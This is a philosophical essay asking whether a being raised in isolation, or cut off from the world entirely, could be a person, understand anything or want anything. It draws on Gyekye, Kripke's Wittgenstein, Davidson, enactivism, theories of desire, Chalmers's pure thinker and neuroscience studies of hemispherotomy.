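African philosophers debate whether a community makes someone a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought the community defines someone as a person, not "some isolated static quality of rationality, will, or memory" (quoted in Ansah and Mensah, *Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism*). In his view, people become persons gradually by meeting the obligations of their place in communal life, and they can fail. As evidence, he cited the use of "it" for babies in English and other languages, and the fact that African communities mourn old people with much more ritual than they do children.

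In *Person and community in African thought* (2002), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected both pieces of evidence. Akan, a language of Ghana, uses the same pronoun for men, women, babies and dogs, so by Menkiti's reasoning no adult would be a person either, however old. The Akan restrain their grief for a dead child because they believe that too much of it could make the mother infertile or prevent the child's rebirth. They say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person", but Gyekye took this as a judgement of his character. He argued that people can fail to achieve social status, but not personhood.

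Gyekye agreed that nobody can develop fully alone, as in the Akan maxim that a person is not a palm tree, complete in itself. But he held that the community "discovers and nurtures" people's capacity to reason and choose rather than creating it. He defined autonomy as having a rational will of one's own with which to set at least some of one's goals, and concluded that the community only partly constitutes a person.

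His main argument is that people sometimes question the values they grew up with and even reject them. He thought that a community's values change because individuals do this, but trade or a drought can also change them. Still, his argument requires only that some people question their community's values, as the hermit evidently did when he left.

By Menkiti's standard, the hermit risks losing his personhood because he no longer meets any obligations to his neighbours. This is a serious charge if he has abandoned people who relied on him. But it concerns his moral standing in the community, which he could lose while still choosing how to live. On Gyekye's view, the neighbours can call him useless without denying that he has a will.

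A child who had never had company would be a harder case for Gyekye. He counted infants as persons because, unlike colts, they have the potential to become moral agents. The lone child would have the same potential, but Gyekye thought people need others to realise it fully. His view therefore makes company necessary for a fully developed will, but leaves open how far the child's will could develop alone.

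## Can a solitary being understand anything?

A child who had always been alone could hardly take a motive as her own without some idea of what she wanted. Many ordinary goals also depend on understanding. A man who wants to reach an island needs at least a rough grasp of what would count as getting there, so that if he runs aground on a sandbank in fog, he can find out that he hasn't arrived. A bacterium swimming toward sugar needs no such understanding. If beings that have always been alone can't understand anything, they may still have drives and habits, but they can't want to reach an island or to know why the tide comes in.

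### A boy raised by a doe

The classic picture of a mind that develops alone is *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a story by Ibn Tufayl, a physician and philosopher in twelfth-century Muslim Spain. Hayy grows up on an island without people. In one of Ibn Tufayl's two versions of how he got there, his mother puts him out to sea in a chest, and in the other he forms out of fermenting clay.

A doe suckles Hayy, and when she dies he wants to bring her back. He finds nothing wrong with her eyes or ears, so he reasons that something hidden in her chest has failed. He cuts her open, finds an empty chamber in her heart, and concludes that whatever used to move her has left. Over the following decades he works out a good deal of natural science and astronomy, and then convinces himself that the world has a maker. He is about fifty when he meets Absal, a hermit from a nearby island, who teaches him to speak. Hayy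 discovers that the religion of Absal's people expresses in images what he already knows.

Hayy's wish to revive the doe has content in the sense that matters here, because he knows what would satisfy it and rules out one explanation after another. The story is not evidence that anyone could reason this way alone, since Ibn Tufayl had teachers and a library and gave Hayy the conclusions. Hayy also has some company, because the doe comes when he cries. But the story's claim is clearly that reason needs only a world to observe and enough time. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought this was impossible.

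### The diary nobody else could read

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known arguments against the possibility that a solitary being could understand anything, though philosophers dispute how far they reach. One concerns a language whose words refer to the speaker's own sensations in a way nobody else could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that a diary in a secret code is not such a language, because someone else could in principle break the code.

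Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in other words, since other people could then understand it, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes the sign. The next day he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If "S" just means the kind of sensation he is having at that moment, he can't be wrong, so he isn't saying anything that could be right. If it means the kind he had yesterday, he needs to have already settled what counts as the same kind, and concentrating on yesterday's sensation didn't settle it.

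The diarist's problem is that he never gave "S" a meaning that he could then remember or forget. Commentators long took this to be an argument about unreliable memory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Anthony Kenny in rejecting that reading. It makes the argument a poor one, because people also misremember things they can all see.

None of this is a strong objection to the case of Hayy. Anyone can look at a doe's heart, so if Hayy had a sign for it, Absal could learn the sign. The entry *Private Language Problem* therefore lists a separate claim, that someone who has always lived alone can't have a language even if other people could understand his sounds. Supporting that claim requires an argument about rules.

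### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004. When his teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way, because he thought he was supposed to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 after that. All the teacher's examples fit his rule as well as hers.

Saul Kripke turned this into a more general puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added any number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic wonders how she knows that this agrees with what she used to mean by "plus". Perhaps she meant another function, which Kripke calls quus:

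- If both numbers are smaller than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

Plus and quus both give 90 for 40 and 50, and they agree on every other sum she has ever done. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus all along, she should now say 5. The sceptic is asking which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, not whether the arithmetic is right.

She might say the method she had in mind was to put two heaps of stones together and count them all. But she has also counted only a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that yields 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more stones.

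A more promising answer is that she was always disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will say that 18 + 7 is 15. We want to call this an error, but if her dispositions determine what she means, then she is correctly working out some odd function for which the answer is 15. Meaning is supposed to settle what she ought to say, and a disposition is only a fact about what she will say.

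The same puzzle arises for desires. The man in the boat wants to reach an island, but he has never considered whether a rock cut off only at high tide would count. If nothing about him determines what he meant by "island", nothing determines what would satisfy his desire.

### Taking Crusoe into the community

In his solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein with some caution, Kripke accepts that there is no such fact and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, they are entitled to say so when they observe that her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. A teacher who sees a child get sum after sum right says that the child has grasped addition, and withdraws this if the child starts answering 5. If we consider the child alone, we can say only that he answers as he feels inclined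 to.

Kripke denied that this implies Robinson Crusoe can't follow rules on his island. He wrote that if we think of Crusoe as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. His claim was only that an individual "considered in isolation" can't follow rules, whether or not he is physically alone. This includes someone in a crowded city, if we consider her without reference to anyone else. Humphrey (1996) argues in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language* that critics who accuse Kripke of ruling out solitary speakers have overlooked this distinction.

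On Kripke's view, readers may say that Hayy understands things if he would pass the tests they use for one another. It is hard to see what their community contributes, since whether he would pass depends on what he is like, and that doesn't change when someone reads about him. Kripke can't say that Hayy's understanding consists in being disposed to pass, because he has already rejected explaining understanding by dispositions. He can only say that readers are entitled to talk this way, which doesn't settle whether Hayy wanted anything before anyone read about him.

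Wright (1984) questions whether Kripke's solution is even coherent. The sceptic can ask about a whole village what he asked about the woman, since the villagers have also done only a finite number of sums. Kripke would reply that he never claimed there was a fact about the village either. But if a group can do without such a fact, perhaps an individual can too. Blackburn (1984) argues that someone could judge her answers today by her own practice over the years, much as members of a community judge one another's answers by theirs.

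### Shared or only sharable?

This dispute is older than Kripke's book. In 1954 A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated whether there could be a private language. Asaro (1994) reports in *A Case for Private Language* that Ayer imagined a Crusoe shipwrecked before he learned to talk. Ayer thought this child could invent words for the things around him, and that his language would be solitary only because nobody else happened to be there.

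One objection is that a solitary child would have no way to check his use of a word. Ayer answered that every check has to end with somebody recognising something. If the child is unsure whether a bird is the kind he has named, he can compare it with a feather he kept, but he has to recognise the feather. Even if he could ask a neighbour, he would have to recognise the word she said. Rhees disagreed, because he thought that making the same sound in the presence of the same bird was only regularity, not yet language.

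Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker later defended something close to Ayer's conclusion as a reading of Wittgenstein. They held that a rule needs a regular practice, which other people must be able to learn but need not actually share. One of their reasons was that the rule alone determines what accords with it, so anyone who writes 1004 after 1000 isn't adding 2, however many people do the same. Colin McGinn even thought God could make a universe whose only inhabitant, from beginning to end, was a creature that followed rules.

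*Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* (Malcolm, 1989) is the fullest reply. Malcolm says the question is whether a person who has been alone since birth could follow rules, since nobody doubts that people follow rules when they are alone, as when they work out their income tax. Baker and Hacker had cited a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only in monologue, whose language an explorer learns to translate. Malcolm answers that these people may have grown up normally and then joined a monastery where the monks are forbidden to talk to one another.

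Malcolm also stresses that rules can exist only if people largely agree in how they follow them. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined people multiplying thousand-digit numbers and getting different results however often they checked, and said this would no longer be calculation. Malcolm accepts that people can follow a rule without consulting each other. A driver doesn't ask other motorists which way a signpost points, but signposts would be useless if everyone read them differently. Wittgenstein also described a caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall for his own amusement. He denied that this alone showed the caveman was following a rule, and asked whether we would say that a thrush gives itself a rule when it repeats a phrase. Malcolm concludes that someone who had always been alone could not have a language, just as they could not carry on a trade.

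This is quite persuasive as an account of what Wittgenstein thought, but that doesn't settle whether the view is true. Malcolm's main philosophical argument is that following a rule must differ from thinking one is following it, and that a person who had never lived among others would have no "foothold" for this difference.

But suppose Hayy marks paths to salt water by cutting one notch in a tree, and paths to fresh water by cutting two. One day he follows a path marked with two notches, tastes salt, and goes back to change the mark to match those on his other saltwater paths. The mark had seemed right to him, and he found out that it was wrong. Malcolm could say that Hayy has merely changed what he does with notches, but that description is strained if Hayy leaves all his other marks as they were and goes on relying on them. Unlike the thrush, Hayy corrects himself by a standard that he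 keeps to elsewhere, and he doesn't need a second person to do that.

Agreement in a community doesn't guarantee that its members are right. If a whole village loses count and holds its festival a day late, everyone is wrong, although everyone agrees. Malcolm would rightly say that this is a mistake only because the villagers normally count in the same way. But Hayy's settled practice could provide the same kind of standard for his notches. In *Man as the Measure*, Pears wonders whether Crusoe's use of his words might drift without his noticing. It might, and this is a good reason for wanting company, but his use of a word can drift from its meaning only if the word already had one.

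### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, argued on different grounds that a creature that had spent its whole life alone would have no thoughts. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, separates two steps in the argument. The first is that interaction with another creature is needed to settle which of its causes a response is about. The second is that communication in language is needed to acquire the idea of objective truth, without which there are no thoughts.

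When Hayy sees a fig, light from the sun bounces off it and forms a pattern at the back of his eye, which sets off signals in his brain. All these events help to cause his response, so one can ask why his thought should be about the fig and not about the pattern in his eye. If Absal is there too, he also responds to the fig, and each man notices the other's response. The causes traced back from each man then meet at the fig. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought that there is no fact about what a lone creature is responding to, not just that the fact is hard to find out.

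But Hayy might be able to triangulate by himself. When he reaches for the fig, one chain of causes runs through his eye and another through his hand, and these also meet at the fig. Davidson's own comparison suggests this. He noted that a man bolted to the ground couldn't tell how far away many things were, but a man who can walk about can take bearings from two places. He introduced the second person for a further kind of triangulation, which he thought our sense of objectivity required.

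A defender can object that the two lines meet only for an onlooker who already treats Hayy's seeing and touching as responses to one thing. The objection is fair for a creature whose senses work separately. But when Hayy sees a fig, he reaches to where he expects to feel it, and if his fingers close on air, he looks again. He treats sight and touch as two ways of getting at the same thing without needing an onlooker to connect them.

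If a solitary individual can't have thoughts with content, it is also unclear that adding a second would help, a question Ludwig raises in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. If neither Hayy nor Absal had any thoughts before they met, each would just be one more thing for the other to react to. Montminy adds that triangulation doesn't rule out the pattern in the eye as a shared kind of cause, since two men looking at a fig have similar patterns in their eyes. Triangulation also doesn't settle whether they are thinking of the fig as a fig, as food or as something purple.

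Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, nevertheless defends this step. She holds that we can't explain how the relevant causes come to determine meaning without bringing in other people. Her best argument is that an outsider can divide a creature's surroundings in any number of ways, so something has to make one of those divisions the relevant one for the creature itself. That demand is reasonable, but Hayy seems to partly meet it when he searches with his fingers.

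The step about truth starts from the claim that to believe something, one has to understand that one could be wrong. Davidson thought people get the idea of being wrong from others. For example, if Absal says there is a lake on the plain and Hayy sees only sand, they realise that one of them must be mistaken.

To learn the same thing from his own past judgements, Hayy would need more than disappointment. Suppose he thinks he sees a lake at noon, walks for an hour and finds sand. Davidson could say that Hayy only has to change his expectations. A dog does as much when it stops coming to a bell that no longer brings food, and it surely doesn't think that its earlier belief was false.

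But suppose Hayy then remembers another lake, which he saw at noon last summer and never visited, and walks out to check whether that one was real. Nothing has happened to make him doubt that lake in particular, so he seems to have worked out that a way of judging which misled him once may have misled him before. If a man with plenty of neighbours did this, we would take it as a sign that he understood he could be wrong. Anyone who denies that Hayy understands this needs a reason other than his being alone.

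According to Montminy, Davidson's arguments show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. Hayy meets that condition, since he learns to talk with Absal soon after they meet. Davidson would have insisted that a thinker needs an actual history, as he did when he denied that Swampman had thoughts. He would then have to explain why Hayy's many years of looking at figs and lakes are the wrong kind of history. If the reason is that people in fact get the idea of error from one another, then company is a cause of understanding rather than part of what understanding is.

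### Can a bacterium make a mistake?

Wittgenstein's remarks on rules are also a problem for the enactive account of norms. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) sympathise with much of the enactive approach but reject its claim that a single organism can set norms for itself.

They compare sense-making with what the pupil does when he writes 1004. He interprets the plus sign in his own way, just as each organism on the enactive account evaluates its surroundings in its own way. His answer doesn't threaten his survival, so it isn't wrong by the standard of self-maintenance, but it is still wrong. If an action were correct whenever it fit some interpretation of the agent's own, every action would be correct and the word "correct" would have no use. They also distinguish following a rule from reacting naturally, because nobody would have to learn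 to count if counting just meant reacting as one was inclined to.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that a person can follow rules alone. Someone can make up a card game for one, play it a few times and forget it. Crusoe can name the trees on his island. A woman who keeps spilling milk from a carton can try holding it the other way round. Other people could share these practices, even if nobody does. But Heras-Escribano and colleagues also think that a person can correct herself only after being brought up in social practices, which teach her that what seems right may not be right.

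One can accept that a rule has to be sharable without accepting that its follower must once have had teachers. The card game doesn't support that further requirement, because everyone who has invented a card game had already learned others. And the woman with the carton seems to learn from the milk on the table.

An enactivist can also reject the comparison with the pupil. What keeps a bacterium alive doesn't depend on how things seem to the bacterium. If it swims toward a chemical that it can't digest but that its sensors can't tell from sugar, it will starve, however attractive it finds the chemical. So what seems good to the bacterium can differ from what is good for it, without a community to define the difference. *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), an earlier paper by the critics, argues that it is often more illuminating to explain living processes by dispositions than to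 call them all normative. Its title fits a norm of bare survival better than it fits adaptivity.

However, Heras-Escribano and colleagues also require that an agent be able to realise it has made a mistake. The bacterium detects that its energy is low, but not that it mistook something else for sugar. The critics are right that this matters. The bacterium has a standard by which it can fail, but it has no idea of that standard, so it can't want sugar in the way Hayy wants to revive the doe.

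They also make a deeper objection, that norms aren't facts of any kind. On their view, saying that a bacterium is searching for food is a way of making sense of its behaviour, not a report of something a biologist could discover in it. This objection would count against the enactive account even if bacteria were much cleverer. Enactivists hold the opposite. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, describes them as holding that biological, cognitive and social norms are continuous.

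Wittgenstein is not clearly one of the critics. In *Enactivism, From A Wittgensteinian Point of View*, Hutto argues that enactivists fully agree with many of Wittgenstein's later remarks, because they too think that minds are rooted in what living beings do, not in detached thought. This agreement leaves open how much of a mind an organism gets from activity alone.

### The shortstop and the man who plays him

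Enactivists disagree about whether people understand things alone or together. The philosopher Alva Noë regards concepts as skills for getting access to the world. He thinks we have to bring the world into view by looking, moving and thinking, and that we can fail. In *The Fragile Nature of the Social Mind* (2015), Kyselo welcomes this account but accuses Noë of "crypto-individualism". Kyselo argues that, in Noë's theory, other people teach us the skills and influence how we use them, but each active body does the understanding on its own.

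She proposes that a human self consists partly of its relations with others. It has to balance being someone in its own right with staying open to other people. If it gives up the first, it loses itself in the company of others, and if it gives up the second, it becomes isolated and rigid. Since the self that understands is social in this way, she concludes that understanding is an achievement shared with others. This goes further than participatory sense-making, which concerns what happens while people interact. She also infers that other people can deny us access to the world by confusing us or shutting us out.

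Noë replies that he never had a heroic loner in mind. He accepts that we depend on others in three ways: we can't encounter people who don't exist, skills such as conversation need a partner, and we develop our skills in personal relationships. He asks whether this is enough to make other people part of our mental lives, and if not, what more Kyselo wants.

Noë's example is a shortstop, a baseball fielder. Nobody can be a shortstop without a team, opponents and the conventions of the game, but the man who plays shortstop existed before he joined the team and will still exist after he retires. Noë thinks being a person is like being a shortstop, because people are persons through roles such as daughter, employer or rebel, by which others can judge them. A human being, like the man who plays shortstop, exists before any of these relationships.

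Noë's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether understanding belongs to the man or to the role. Some understanding clearly belongs to the role, since nobody could grasp what it is to steal second base, or want to do it, without baseball. But knowing that a fig is ripe, or that a path leads to salt water, seems to belong to the man.

Kyselo could answer that even when we are alone we often presuppose another person's point of view. That is probably true of people who grew up with others. But she also claims that without *continuous* interaction there would be no human self as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a hermit who has understood his bean plants well for twenty years. To defend the claim, she would have to count his memories of other people as interaction, which would make it much weaker. This defence also wouldn't help with Hayy, who has no such memories when he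 opens the doe's chest to find out what has gone wrong.

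## Could a mind cut off from the world still want something?

Hayy grew up without people, but he could still reach for figs and lose a doe. A mind that couldn't see, hear, feel or move anything would be more isolated than he was. Whether it could still want something depends partly on what wanting is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three theories of wanting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act. The simplest form of this theory can't be right, because a man can be disposed to stutter without wanting to. Michael Smith therefore adds beliefs, so that a man wants coffee if he is disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to get him some. In Robert Stalnaker's similar version, from *Inquiry* (1984), the man wants coffee if he is disposed to act in ways that would tend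 to get him some if his beliefs were true. If he walks to a café without knowing that it closed last week, the walk still shows that he wants coffee.

A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A wine glass in a padded box is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, a man who wakes up paralysed can still want coffee, because he would reach for the cup if his arm obeyed him. This is harder to say about a creature that never had anything like an arm. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that the theory of desire as a disposition to act becomes trivial if anyone who would act if they were able counts as disposed to act. A rubber ball isn't fragile just because it would shatter if it were made of glass.

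On another theory, wanting is a disposition to feel. The man wants coffee if he is disposed to be pleased when it seems he will get some and displeased when it seems he won't. A being that couldn't act could want things in this sense, as long as it was conscious. But anyone who holds this theory has to explain pleasure without mentioning desire. *Pleasure and Desire* reports that most philosophers explain pleasures as experiences that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, it would be circular to say that an isolated mind wants something because getting it would be a pleasure.

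Timothy Schroeder proposed a third theory in 2004, based on the brain's reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine. When a rat turns left in a maze and finds cheese, its reward system responds, making the rat more likely to turn left next time. Schroeder thinks that to want something is to treat it as a reward in this way, so that representing it drives learning. On his view, the rat's running and its pleasure are only effects of the desire. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified dopamine release with pleasure, but rats that have lost their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes, which supports Schroeder's view over hers.

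His theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is likely to seem outlandish, since we usually think of desires as tied to actions and feelings. The idea seems a little less strange if the creature learns new ways of thinking. For example, if it kept solving puzzles by starting with the smallest numbers, it might start there more often. Its thinking would then have changed because it treated solutions as a reward.

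Some philosophers don't define desire by any single feature. On their view, someone who wants coffee typically acts to get it, enjoys the prospect, keeps thinking about it and believes it would be good, but only needs to have enough of these features. A mind that couldn't act could therefore still want something if it had enough of the others, though it would be an unusual case, as a penguin is an unusual bird because it can't fly.

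### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson invented a race of creatures in *Mental Reality* (1994) to argue against the action theory, which says that wanting something requires a disposition to act. His Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but they can't behave in any way and aren't disposed to. One of them might hope for rain all week, feel disappointed as each cloud passes over, and be delighted when the rain falls.

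An action theorist can reply that nothing makes the creature's state a desire, and that Strawson has merely called it one. Suppose two Weather Watchers both expect rain, and one wants it while the other dreads it. Two farmers who differed in this way would act differently. One might sow seed while the other hurried to get the hay in. The Weather Watchers do nothing, so the action theorist sees no difference between them that could make one state a desire and the other an aversion.

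Strawson can answer that they feel different, and they do, but being pleased when the rain comes isn't enough to have wanted it. A woman can be delighted by a present she had never thought of wanting. The Weather Watcher is a more convincing case because it also minds the dry days and keeps thinking about clouds. The example therefore supports the view that wanting has several marks more than it supports a theory based on pleasure alone. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley also accepts the story as an objection to the action theory, but complains that Strawson hardly argues for his claim that desire has a special tie to pleasure.

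Even if the Weather Watcher wants rain, its desire doesn't move it to do anything. Intrinsic motivation here means being moved to act, so the creature could have desires and still lack motivation. As Milligan points out, however, Strawson has only overt behaviour in mind. People also do things in their heads. A Weather Watcher might spend a night working out whether an east wind usually brings rain, starting again if it loses count. That would be a mental action, perhaps motivated by curiosity.

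The action theory can allow this desire. The creature is disposed to think in whatever way it believes will lead to the answer, and nothing prevents it from doing so. Its curiosity is therefore a better candidate for motivation than its hope for rain. But although the Weather Watchers can't act on the world, they can still sense it, for instance by feeling the wind.

### The floating man and the pure thinker

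In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man without sensations. Like Swampman, the man comes into existence all at once as an adult. He floats in air that he can't feel, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch one another. Avicenna thought the man would be certain that he existed, although he wouldn't know that he had arms or that anything existed outside him. Many interpreters think Avicenna meant to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta later used the example to argue for the more modest conclusion that self-awareness doesn't require knowledge from the senses.

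The example doesn't support the idea that the man would want anything. He judges that he exists, but he could do so while being indifferent to whether he went on existing. One could add that he is bored or wonders where he is, but that would assume he has motives without arguing for it. Chalmers (2024) also points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the man is able to see and to feel touch. He just has nothing to see or touch, and he may still sense his own body from the inside.

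Chalmers, who first gave his paper as a lecture in January 2023, goes further. He describes a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and that has no mental imagery. He argues for its possibility in three steps:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, such as a computer system without inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
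2. What we seem able to conceive is possible, unless there is some particular reason to think it isn't.
3. Nobody has found a convincing reason of that kind.

A discovery that thinking has a hidden nature involving the senses or the body would be a convincing reason to believe that a mind without them couldn't think. Some theorists claim that all thinking partly consists in bodily action, or that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports such claims only for some thinking. Seeing may well be part of fully understanding "red", but it is much harder to believe that it is part of understanding "two". He allows that arithmetic may require mental acts, but sees little reason to think it requires the ability to move a body.

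This argument concerns only what is possible. Chalmers thinks an actual human born without any working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think.

He also accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. It could think about itself, numbers and causes, and it could suppose that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully understand redness or pain, and it couldn't think about water or a particular person the way we do. It therefore couldn't want a glass of water or miss a friend. At most it could want something more abstract, such as to know whether any other thinker exists.

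Chalmers counts desiring as a kind of thinking, but his argument is about judgements. A pure thinker that made judgements might still want nothing. On the pleasure theory, it would have to be able to enjoy something in order to want anything. Catherine Wilson, whom Chalmers quotes, argued that a soul without a body, as Descartes understood it, would feel neither pleasure nor pain. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker wouldn't be much fun. If the satisfaction of finishing a proof is partly a bodily feeling, a pure thinker couldn't have that either. On Schroeder's theory, a pure thinker would need something that functioned as a reward system in order to want anything, but it wouldn't need feelings.

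Chalmers's own example supports a better argument that a pure thinker could be motivated. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, the thinker has to take up the question and keep working on it. If it abandons two approaches before it finds a proof, something has to explain why it kept trying, and a desire to know the answer would explain it.

But a program that mechanically searches for proofs also gives up on dead ends and tries something else, and few people think such a program is curious. An enactivist could therefore accept that a pure thinker can do arithmetic and still deny that the result matters to it, since it loses nothing if it never finds the proof. This seems more plausible than denying that a pure thinker thinks at all, but it assumes that things matter to an agent only if they affect whether the agent or one of its habits keeps going. That assumption doesn't fit easily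 with people's interest in prime numbers, which can begin the first time someone hears of a problem about them.

### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers often imagine a brain that works normally in a tank of nutrients. In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson asked what such a tank would have to do. Active parts of a brain need more blood within seconds, so the tank would have to respond to the brain's activity rather than supply nutrients at a steady rate. It would also have to remove waste and maintain the right chemical balance.

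The vat would also have to send the brain suitable signals. A brain is always active, and its current activity affects how it responds to a signal, so nobody could just play it a recording of someone else's day. If the brain sent a command to turn its head, the signals it received would have to change as they do when a real head turns. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a vat that met these demands would be a substitute body, through which the brain dealt with a world. The example would then not show that a brain can have a mind by itself.

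This is a good objection to the claim that a bare brain could have an ordinary person's experience, but a weaker one to the claim that it could have a much poorer mental life. A brain trying to finish a sum wouldn't need the view to change whenever it tried to turn its head. It would still need blood, but that doesn't show whether the blood supply is part of its wanting to finish or only keeps it alive.

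In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini raise a similar question about whether the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are part of what makes up consciousness or only trigger the cortical activity that makes it up. If they are only a trigger, something else could take their place, just as a cigarette can start the same forest fire as lightning.

Researchers have already built a simple vat. In experiments that Bayne and colleagues describe, Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. For several hours it restored circulation in the small blood vessels and some of the cells' normal functions, and some connections between neurons became active without any stimulation. The brains had no sensory input or motor output. The researchers found no electrical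 activity across the brain as a whole, but they had used a solution that suppressed neural activity. The experiments show that brain cells can be kept going for a few hours without a substitute for the outside world, but not that a brain in this condition could want anything or even be conscious.

### Dreams, ketamine and paralysis

People lose most of their contact with the world every night. During a dream, the brain blocks most signals from the senses and inhibits the neurons that move the muscles. A woman who dreams that she is late for a train seems to want to catch it, although there is no train and her legs stay still. An action theorist can accept this, since the dreamer would run if her brain weren't keeping her muscles from moving.

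Some people have remained conscious while largely cut off from their bodies and surroundings. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world so thoroughly that surgeons can operate, yet some patients have vivid and even terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which damages the nerves outside the brain, patients become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. Doctors can mistake this condition for brain death, but some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed.

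Someone who is terrified presumably wants the experience to stop, so these cases are fairly good evidence that people can want things while they have almost no exchange with their surroundings. But all these people had spent years seeing, moving and talking, and most still had some connection to their surroundings, so we can learn little from these cases about a mind that never had any contact with a world.

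### Recordings from disconnected cortex

In 2020, Bayne and colleagues suggested that surgeons might already be creating "islands of awareness", their term for streams of consciousness that aren't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between a damaged half of the brain and the rest of the nervous system, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other half keeps the patient awake and able to communicate, but the patient can't tell anyone whether the disconnected half is aware of anything.

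*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) examines the state of such tissue using electrical recordings from the scalps of ten children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings. Some recordings were from before the operation and others from between about seven months and three years after it. The researchers excluded any stretch that contained signs of epilepsy.

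Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of the brain's electrical activity falls from slow waves to fast ones. With an exponent of −2, for example, power falls to a quarter when the frequency doubles, while with −3 it falls to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, which is typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. Values on the connected side resembled those of wakefulness, while values on the disconnected side fell between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). However, the disconnected side's slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeper's, and it lacked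 the brief bursts of faster activity that normally accompany such sleep.

The researchers cautiously conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. People who wake from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience in about 70 per cent of cases, but they do report something in the rest. People with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome can also be conscious while slow waves dominate their brain recordings. Electrodes on the scalp may also miss a small region that is more awake than the tissue around it.

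Brain scans have given more mixed results. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children and found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of minimally conscious patients. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people to examine the default-mode network, a set of brain areas that become more active together when people remember, daydream or think about the future.

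In the eight patients whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, areas of this network still rose and fell together about as much as they do in healthy people. Their activity was less strongly opposed to that of areas outside the network than it is in healthy people, which might mean that the hemisphere is less conscious, if it is conscious at all. Bauer and colleagues regard activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not enough to show that it is present. Colombo and colleagues had already pointed out that networks like this can also persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma. The scans are therefore compatible with the hemisphere being in a state like sleep.

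None of these researchers tried to measure motivation, and the operation is a poor test of whether isolation destroys it. It cuts the cortex off not only from the world but also from the deeper brain structures that keep it awake and the midbrain cells that supply it with dopamine. In the recordings, the healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections with the other hemisphere, but it had kept its inputs from these deeper regions, and its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the slow waves come mainly from the loss of those inputs.

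A disconnected hemisphere therefore probably wants nothing. If it isn't conscious, it can't take pleasure in anything, and on Schroeder's theory it lacks the system that would make anything a reward. It probably isn't trying to work anything out either, because its activity is so close to that of deep sleep. But these limits come from losing the rest of the brain. A whole brain that had lost only its senses and muscles would still have the systems that keep it awake and make some things rewards, so the recordings provide little evidence about whether it could want something.

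### Brain tissue that never had a world

Cerebral organoids are small three-dimensional structures, grown from stem cells, that resemble parts of a developing brain. According to Bayne and colleagues, by 2020 some organoids had mature neurons and produced complex waves somewhat like the brain waves of premature babies, but they still lacked blood vessels and the overall layout of a brain. Bayne and colleagues thought that scientists might soon grow organoids much more like a developing human brain.

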